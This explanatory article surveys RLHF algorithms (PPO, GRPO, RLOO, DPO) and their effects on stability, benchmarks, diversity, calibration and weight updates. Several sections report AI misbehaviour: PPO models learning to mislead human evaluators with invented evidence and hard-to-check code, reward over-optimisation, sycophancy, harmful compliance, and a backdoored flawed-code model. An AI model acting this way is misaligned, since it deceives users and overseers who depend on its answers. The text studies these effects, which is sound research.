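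Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this kind of drift, which accumulates with every step, is the main cause of the instability, and adds a correction to the gradient that cancels it. In tests on models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters that sampled with low-precision numbers, the correction did at least as well as methods that reweight tokens by probability ratios, and its lead grew as the mismatch increased.

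Asynchronous training, in which generation continues while the trainer updates the weights, also makes some samples out of date. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first makes the generation and training programs compute identical probabilities, then corrects for old weights with PPO's ratio, but without clipping. Training stayed stable for 20,000 updates, worked with samples up to 64 weight versions old, and ran 2.4 times as fast as a synchronous version. These results come from a REINFORCE-type algorithm on math and tool use, not from PPO with a reward model.

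Ryabinin considers complete agreement between the programs impractical because it would slow generation too much. But Shen and colleagues report exact agreement on every sampled token for one DeepSeek model with an 8.7% loss of generation speed, which is modest if other models can match it.

### Signs of collapse

A PPO run can fail even when all the metrics developers naturally watch look healthy. Zheng and colleagues saw the loss converge and the reward rise while people and GPT-4 judged that the responses were not improving. The signs of failure were a jump in KL divergence from the SFT model, longer responses, and lower perplexity. The lower perplexity meant that the policy had become very sure of a few fixed patterns.

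Hugging Face had two such runs with its 1-billion-parameter models. Both reached higher penalised rewards than the healthy runs, at KL divergences of around 50 and 85, but their summaries became strings of words without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred these summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The reward model was part of the cause, since at that size its choices agreed with GPT-3.5's only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger reward models.

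Zheng and colleagues combined the most useful measures in a recipe called PPO-max. It normalises and clips rewards using their running history, adds a KL penalty at each token, and trains the value model before PPO starts. It also limits gradient size and changes in the value predictions, reuses few old samples, and mixes in next-token prediction on pretraining text. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts about harmful topics, people preferred the PPO-max model's responses in 62% of comparisons and the SFT model's in 5%. For ordinary helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. Zheng and colleagues designed the recipe for stability, and they caution that a stable run isn't necessarily a better one.

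The table gives typical settings from their work, the two Hugging Face projects, Xu and colleagues, and Haque and colleagues.

| Setting | Typical values |
|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | $5\times10^{-7}$ to $1\times10^{-5}$ |
| Value-model learning rate | $1.65\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Responses per batch | 128 to 512, or 32 for very small models |
| Clipping range $\epsilon$ | 0.2 |
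| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.05 to 0.1, or adaptive with a target of 6 |
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | 1 |
| GAE parameter $\lambda$ | 0.95 or 1 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 to 1 |
| Longest response | 53 tokens for summaries, 256 for dialogue, 1,024 for code |
| Score for an unfinished response | −1 |

The effect of a KL target depends on whether it applies to each token or to the whole continuation. OpenAI's target of 6 applied to a whole 24-token continuation, which is 0.25 per token. Haque and colleagues describe theirs as 6 per token. Taken literally, this would allow the policy to make a typical token about 400 times as likely as under the SFT model, so the controller would hardly ever increase the penalty.

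### Training without a value model

Dropping the value model saves memory and makes the advantages simpler to calculate. Lambert, in the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his textbook, attributes much of the appeal of REINFORCE-style algorithms to these benefits. These algorithms generate several responses to each prompt and use the average score as the expected reward.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues promoted for RLHF in 2024, compares each response with the average of the others. For $K$ responses with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_K$, the advantage of response $i$ is

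$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the estimate unbiased. GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced the same year for mathematical reasoning, compares each response with the average of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

Suppose a model answers a math problem four times and gets it right once. RLOO gives the correct answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −0.33, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. Within one prompt, the two methods differ only in scale. Across prompts, the difference matters because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. If a reward model scores two responses 0.50 and 0.51, GRPO assigns them advantages of −1 and 1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 10. This does little harm with an automatic check,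 but with a learned reward model it can turn noise into a full-sized update.

Both methods need several responses per prompt, and they learn nothing from a prompt if all its responses earn the same reward. They also give every token in a response the same advantage. If a solution contains one mistake after 300 sound steps, training makes the whole solution less likely. PPO's value model is meant to separate the good steps from the bad one, but it often does so poorly.

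Equal advantages can also narrow the range of responses. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked out how an update changes entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. Raising one token's raw score lowers the entropy $H$ if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$, and raises it otherwise. With two tokens at 80% and 20%, the threshold is 61%, so entropy falls if training rewards the common token and rises if it rewards the rare one. A successful response usually consists mostly of likely tokens. When training rewards all of them together, entropy can fall quickly, and the model stops trying alternatives.

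Some developers have kept the value model and tried to make it work for long responses. With $\lambda=0.95$, hardly any of the final reward directly reaches a token hundreds of positions earlier. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which avoids the problem but makes the advantages noisier. VC-PPO, a 2025 method from ByteDance, trains the value model before PPO begins. It then uses $\lambda=1$ for the value model's targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. ByteDance's VAPO, from the same year, also raises the policy's $\lambda$ as responses get longer.

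### Training without a reward model or fresh samples

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, removes much more. It relies on the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$, which is impractical to compute, cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy itself, where $y_w$ is the response that people preferred and $y_l$ the other one:

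$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Training needs only the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of comparisons. It skips generating text, which is usually the slowest part of PPO.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. With $\beta=0.1$, it starts at 0.69. Raising the preferred response's log-probability by 2 and lowering the other's by 3 reduces it to 0.47, but so does lowering the preferred response's by 1 and the other's by 6. Hugging Face found that both generally fell during training, so even the preferred responses became less likely. The lost probability shifts to responses that aren't in the comparison data.

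Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses. People have compared only A and B, and preferred A. A policy that gives A 10%, B nothing and C 90% reaches the lowest possible DPO loss, even if C is terrible. PPO guards against this by generating responses from the current policy. Once C becomes common, PPO generates it, and the reward model and the KL penalty apply to it, whereas DPO never checks what the policy now writes. Xu and colleagues instead argue that PPO can't end up with such a policy because the reference model gives C a probability of zero. This overstates the contrast, since a real language model never gives any response exactly zero, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons has not seen C either.

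DPO also predicts human choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model, based on the score that the DPO loss implies for every response. Hugging Face trained both on the same data in the same order and found this gap on unseen choices at all three model sizes.

### PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on dialogue, safety and code. In the table, iterated DPO means generating new responses with the current model, labeling them with a reward model or automatic tests, and repeating DPO on those labeled responses. The dialogue and safety rows are for Llama 2 7B, and the code rows are for Code Llama 34B.

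| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, separate reward model's score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness score in the safety test | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems | 3.9% | Not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests problems | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

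GPT-4 preferred PPO's response on 42 of 100 dialogue prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DPO also had a lower reward score than PPO, but iterated DPO, which trains on fresh samples, closed more than half of that gap, so the lack of fresh samples explains much of it.

In the safety test, DPO's result depended heavily on the starting model and the training pairs. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO produced safe responses only 55.4% of the time. This rose to 95.8% after extra SFT on safe responses and after removing all pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. PPO reached 99.5% without either step and was also much more helpful.

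The largest differences are on code, where the reward came from tests rather than human preferences. PPO's advantage there depended on model size and implementation. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO did slightly worse than SFT alone on APPS. With the 34-billion-parameter model, PPO came out ahead of iterated DPO only after tuning. The untuned version solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, compared with 34.2% for iterated DPO.

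*Unpacking DPO and PPO* found a much smaller difference when the reward came from preference data. The researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model with each method on the same five preference datasets, one at a time. PPO's average score across a broad set of tests was higher than DPO's for every dataset, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean of 0.7.

The differences between PPO and DPO were more consistent across datasets for some skills than for others. PPO's 2.9-point lead in coding appeared on all five datasets. Its 2.3-point lead in safety came entirely from one, Chatbot Arena, where DPO made the model much less safe. PPO scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness, mostly because of one dataset. PPO-trained models also wrote out their reasoning on math problems far more often, which may explain part of their 1.3-point lead in reasoning.

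The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Making PPO's reward model about five times larger raised accuracy on grade-school math from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall average by only 0.6 points. These results make DPO a reasonable choice for a team with a good preference dataset and limited computing power. PPO makes more sense when the policy must find solutions missing from the data, as in programming, and the team has the resources to tune it.

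### What developers use in late 2026

Few developers now rely on a single preference-training stage after SFT. Lambert's December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes many rounds of generating and scoring responses, with DPO, PPO or rejection sampling as the optimization step. Separate reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards is now central to training and uses more computing power than the preference stage.

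DeepSeek-R1 set the pattern for this in January 2025. DeepSeek first used GRPO on a base model without SFT to produce examples of long reasoning. It then trained the final model in stages, with SFT on reasoning, reinforcement learning, SFT on selected responses and more reinforcement learning. A GRPO run with an automatic check and no KL penalty needs only one of PPO's four networks, the policy.

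In 2026, several developers adopted multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which first appeared in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. They train specialist models for different domains, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, then train one final model to match the specialists on responses that the final model generates. The specialists can provide detailed feedback on each token, which GRPO lacks. Lambert names DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models trained this way.

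Open software has moved in the same direction. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes a GRPO trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library, that runs generation and training on separate machines and sends only small LoRA updates between them, sometimes just a few megabytes. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning at the frontier is now mostly a problem of engineering, stability and speed, and much of his lecture covers asynchronous systems and mismatched engines.

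OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do not disclose the exact algorithms they use to train their leading models. Even for the original ChatGPT, Lambert writes only that it was "largely known" that OpenAI used a variant of PPO. He also lists the latest GPT models among those that use multi-teacher distillation, but this does not reveal which algorithm trained the teachers or whether PPO is still used at all.

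## How PPO training changes what a model says

OpenAI's InstructGPT results compare GPT-3, the SFT baseline and the PPO models, which helps show what each training stage changed. The comparison is only approximate because PPO started from a more lightly fine-tuned model than the SFT baseline. The models date from 2022 and their scores are outdated, but the breakdown by stage is still useful.

### InstructGPT before and after PPO

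Labelers liked GPT-3's responses least. Adding examples of good behaviour to the prompt improved them, SFT improved them further, and PPO further still. Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the improved prompt 71% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73% of the time, and this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of PPO. Training the largest PPO model took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

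Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They judged how well a response did what the customer asked, and GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task, so their preference isn't evidence that the smaller model knew more. InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain leave its altered state.

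The differences between training stages are clearer on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models, as scored by automatic classifiers. PPO-ptx is the version of PPO training with pretraining text mixed in.

| Answers | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
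| True and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all of the increase came from uninformative answers. After PPO, nearly every true answer was also informative. The classifiers may somewhat overstate PPO's improvement, since Ouyang and colleagues describe the improvement in human ratings as small but significant. The smallest PPO-ptx model was an exception, doing slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. On customers' tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

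PPO's effect on toxicity depended on the instructions in the prompt. With an instruction to be respectful, the average toxicity score of the 175-billion-parameter models was 0.233 for GPT-3, 0.199 after SFT and 0.196 for PPO-ptx, so PPO barely lowered it beyond SFT. Without that instruction, GPT-3 and PPO-ptx scored about the same. With an instruction to be biased and offensive, the score was 0.285 for GPT-3, 0.256 for SFT and 0.427 for PPO. PPO had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 wrote more questions of the same kind, while InstructGPT gave advice. Neither of two tests for social bias showed an improvement over GPT-3.

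According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 classifiers checked responses against written rules during RLHF and gave the model an extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. An early version of GPT-4 refused to help someone find cheap cigarettes, while the later version warned about smoking and then suggested places to look. GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but that figure compares two different models, so it doesn't measure the effect of the reinforcement learning stage.

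### Benchmark losses and the pretraining remedy

PPO also made InstructGPT worse at several standard language tests. Researchers call such losses an alignment tax. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC, a series of questions about a passage | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
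| DROP, counting and arithmetic on a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the likely continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, whether a passage supports a claim | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The large drops come between SFT and PPO, and PPO-ptx recovers most of them. It does so by adding a term to the objective:

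$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining text}}\left[\ln\pi(z)\right]$$

The first term is the usual penalised reward. The second, weighted by $\kappa$, rises when the policy gives a higher probability to ordinary pretraining text $z$. OpenAI set $\kappa$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every response the policy generated, which doubled the training time. Labelers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained with plain PPO.

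PPO-ptx only partly reversed the decline on DROP. Without worked examples in the prompt, the score was 27.5 for GPT-3, 15.8 after SFT, 13.1 after PPO and 15.2 after PPO-ptx. Most of the decline occurred during SFT.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty as an alternative to the pretraining term. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised the coefficient to 2, a hundred times the default. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still didn't recover, even when they measured the penalty from the original GPT-3. This is probably because the KL penalty applies only to responses the policy writes for customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve behaviour on other kinds of text, which the pretraining term acts on directly.

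Anthropic's results looked much better. Bai and colleagues tested their models before and after RLHF on seven language benchmarks. The smaller models got worse, but on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no examples and scored about the same when it included some. RLHF also raised the programming scores of models that Anthropic had already fine-tuned on code. Bai and colleagues attribute these results partly to model size, since larger models forget less during fine-tuning, and they warn against extrapolating from experiments on small models.

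Model size can't be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT's losses grew with it. From SFT to PPO, the SQuADv2 score with worked examples rose by 1.5 points at 1.3 billion parameters, but fell by 1.6 at 6 billion and by 14.0 at 175 billion. The kind of test probably also matters. In most of Anthropic's benchmarks, the model chooses among fixed options. InstructGPT's biggest losses were on tests where the model writes an answer and a program compares its wording with a reference. TriviaQA also needs a written answer. Preference training changes how a model phrases things, which can lower such a score even when the content is right. The published scores don't show how much of the loss came from phrasing and how much from reduced skill.

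OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but RLHF greatly improved its score.

### Less variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT and PPO on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They trained it to summarise Reddit posts, with a KL coefficient of 0.05, then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They measured variety in three ways:

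- the number of distinct short word sequences, adjusted for length
- the average distance in meaning between summaries, according to a separate language model
- how often sentences from different summaries contradicted each other rather than implied each other

By the first two measures, summaries of the same post were much less varied after PPO than after SFT. The third measure showed no meaningful difference.

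Comparing one summary from each post showed that PPO's summaries of different posts were slightly more alike than SFT's, which suggests that the policy had drifted towards a single style regardless of the input. The reward model alone doesn't account for this, because using the same model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries left variety across posts at least as high as under SFT.

A stronger KL penalty made the summaries worse and less varied. The closed-form solution suggests the opposite effect on variety, since a larger penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. Kirk and colleagues don't explain the result, but it is a reason to be careful about using that formula to predict how a real PPO run will affect variety.

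The evidence for a loss of variety comes mainly from this one task, although a second family of models showed the same trends across five sizes. On general instructions, early tests showed no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and PPO. The researchers suspect that their measures work poorly on long responses. PPO also tends to lengthen responses, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

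With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO models beat the SFT models on familiar inputs and on unfamiliar ones, such as news articles for a model trained on Reddit posts. Compared with familiar prompts, performance dropped less for PPO than for SFT on instructions with several dependent steps, but it dropped about the same amount for both on the news articles.

Later work finds a similar loss of variety with other rewards. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), which studied reinforcement learning on maths problems with automatically checked answers, reports that SFT and reinforcement learning both made answers less varied than the base model's, and that reinforcement learning did so far more. SFT nevertheless increased the number of plausible next tokens at each point, so variety among tokens can rise while variety among finished answers falls. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning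 of Large Language Models* also distinguishes the two, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% probability should be correct. Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. If a model is 90% confident on 100 questions and gets 70 of them right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

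Pretraining favours good calibration because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. A reward for correct answers can make the model overconfident. Suppose a model can't tell a group of two-option questions apart, and A is the right answer to 60% of them. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 60%. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, A's expected reward is 0.2 higher than B's. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^{2}$, or 7.4, which raises its probability to 92%. The policy earns more reward, but its token probabilities overstate how often A is right.

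OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, by comparing the probability the model gave each option with how often that option was correct. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Because the comparison covers all training after pretraining, it doesn't show how much of the decline came from reinforcement learning.

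Newer measurements are mixed, and they involve DPO or undisclosed methods instead of PPO. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) grouped answers by meaning and found that even base models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, but that post-training could break this calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured calibration errors of 21.2% for GPT-4o and 25.2% for a Llama 3.1 8B model after SFT and DPO. Using a pretrained model's confidence to correct that of each model reduced the errors to 7.0% and 5.4%. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that a further round of fine-tuning designed to restore calibration improved it in poorly calibrated DPO models.

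However, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration errors than their base models at every size tested, and their confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Post-training therefore often worsens calibration, but not always. Simple corrections restore much of the lost calibration, which suggests that much of the damage is to how the model expresses confidence.

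### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether PPO makes people worse at judging a model's answers. They compared 7-billion-parameter models after SFT with the same models after PPO, which isolates the effect of the PPO stage.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the other task, the model wrote a program and received a reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. The researchers used this reward because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

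The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had produced an answer. The correctness of the answers barely changed after PPO, but the evaluators approved them more often.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
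|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

When models were trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were less accurate than chance. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. Their faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. This is a form of reward over-optimisation in which the policy gets higher ratings from human judges as well as from the reward model.

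The time limits matter a great deal, because three minutes is very little for a passage of that length. Evaluators were already wrong about 40% of the time before PPO. The programming setup also directly rewarded passing easy tests, so it is unsurprising that training produced programs that passed them and failed harder ones. The result with Chatbot Arena preferences is the most worrying, because developers commonly use such data and Wen and colleagues had not designed that reward to be easy to fool.

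They also tried to detect the misleading answers from the models' activations, but the method did no better than chance. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger.

### Agreeing with the user

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI partly attributed the change to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the influence of the main reward. OpenAI did not say which reinforcement learning algorithm it had used, so the episode is evidence about optimising for user approval, not about PPO in particular.

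Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a learned reward increases it. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief and divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. They then apply the closed-form solution for the ideal policy. If the reference model agrees with probability $p$, training changes that probability by

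$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1-m_0)$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing responses, $m_0$ is the same average over the correcting ones, and $Z$ is the average over all responses. Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time. If every response that agrees scores 1.0, every response that corrects the user scores 0.8, and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{2}$ and agreement rises to 76%. If the reference model never agreed with the error, the ideal policy would never agree either.

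When the KL penalty is strong, only the average scores matter, so agreement grows if agreeing responses score higher on average. When the penalty is weaker, a few very high scores can outweigh a lower average. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and 10% score 2, while all correcting responses score 1. Agreeing responses then average 0.2, well below the correcting responses' average of 1. At $\beta=1$, $m_1$ is 1.6 and $m_0$ is 2.7, so agreement falls. At $\beta=0.2$, $m_1$ is about 2,200 and $m_0$ is about 150, so agreement rises. The same reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy when the KL penalty is strong and increase it when the penalty is weak.

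The bias in the reward comes from the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it depends on the average log-odds with which labelers prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, not on which kind wins more often. Suppose labelers compare one agreeing response with ten corrections. They prefer it to nine of them 60% of the time, but to the tenth, an excellent one, only 1% of the time. The average log-odds is (9 × 0.405 − 4.595)/10, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction even though the agreeing response wins most of the pairings.

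Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may believe the mistake in it. They didn't test this, but thumbs-up ratings do come from the person who wrote the prompt.

To measure how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake, researchers took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic over the whole set than its SFT counterpart.

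The theory doesn't directly explain that last result, because the reward favoured correction on most of the prompts. Large increases in agreement on the other prompts could have outweighed small decreases on these, or very high scores for a few agreeing responses could have mattered more than the averages. The test responses may also have been unrepresentative, since the researchers instructed a model to agree or disagree instead of sampling its usual answers.

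Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=r-\lambda A,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\;\beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

$A$ is 1 for an agreeing response and 0 otherwise. In the 30% example, $\lambda$ is 0.2, which cancels the difference in scores and returns agreement to 30%. They prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. The penalty removes the increase in sycophancy but leaves any that the starting model already had. A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average.

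The proof assumes that training reaches the ideal policy exactly, and the analysis of labeler bias assumes unlimited comparison data. The correction needs a detector that recognises both the user's false belief and the response's agreement with it. Agreement can be implicit, for example when a response leaves out facts that contradict the user. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to exploit its errors. Earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by penalising agreement when selecting the best of several responses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, so it is still unknown whether the correction would preserve the other benefits of RLHF in a PPO run.

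## How much the weights change

PPO can change a model's answers a great deal while leaving most of its weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models before and after each stage of training. Across seven algorithms, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after the reinforcement learning stage, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. For the PPO model, it was 80.8%. An update that leaves most weights unchanged is called sparse. The paper counts DPO and similar methods as reinforcement learning, although they train on fixed sets of responses.

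Two weights counted as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, and some of the results depend heavily on that tolerance. In the table, KTO trains on responses individually labelled good or bad, and PRIME is an on-policy method that scores the steps of a solution.

| Method | Model | Unchanged within $10^{-5}$ | Unchanged within $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
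| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | 77.0% | 75.3% |

By the stricter test, almost half of the PPO model's weights had changed. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values lie closer together near zero. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring values are less than 0.00001 apart, so the looser test can miss a real change.

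The PPO result also comes from a single mathematics model, math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl. Its reward came from a checker that scores each step of a solution and was trained on automatically generated labels. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites this result as evidence about "PPO-based RLHF", but the reward did not involve human preferences. The DPO and KTO models learned from preference data, but without PPO.

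### Sparse updates and low-rank updates

The changed weights were spread across the whole network, with a similar share in every layer and nearly every kind of weight matrix. Only the layer normalisation weights, a small set that rescales the vectors between steps, stayed almost unchanged.

A sparse update is different from a low-rank one. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer's output. Here are two possible updates to a matrix of nine weights:

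$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&0\\0&0.1&0\\0&0&0.1\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

Update $A$ is sparse, since it changes only three weights, but its rank is 3, the maximum. Update $B$ changes all nine weights but has a rank of 1, because it always adds the same amount to all three outputs. LoRA restricts training to low-rank updates like $B$.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates were sparse but nearly full-rank. In the four models they measured, none of which was trained with PPO, the rank was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. Full rank is easy to reach. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can reach it with only 4,096 non-zero entries, or 0.02% of the total, and even random rounding errors can produce them.

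Rank counts a very weak direction the same as a strong one. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared it with stable rank, which gives more weight to the strong directions:

$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots+\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The $\sigma$ values are the strengths of the directions, in descending order. If the strengths are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the rank is 4 but the stable rank is 12/9, or about 1.3.

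Altaf fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with SFT and counted the directions in the weight updates that were at least 1% as strong as the strongest. The count was 97% of the maximum, close to the 99.6% for random noise. However, the stable rank was 4.5 times lower than for noise, and about eight times lower after DPO. The updates therefore had a few strong directions and many weak ones. This shape is weak evidence of what the model learned, because DPO produced it even when Altaf randomly swapped half of the preference labels.

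### Retraining only the changed weights

To test whether the unchanged weights mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model normally and recorded which weights had changed. They then repeated the training from the same starting model, with all the other weights frozen. They ran this test with DPO and PRIME, not with PPO.

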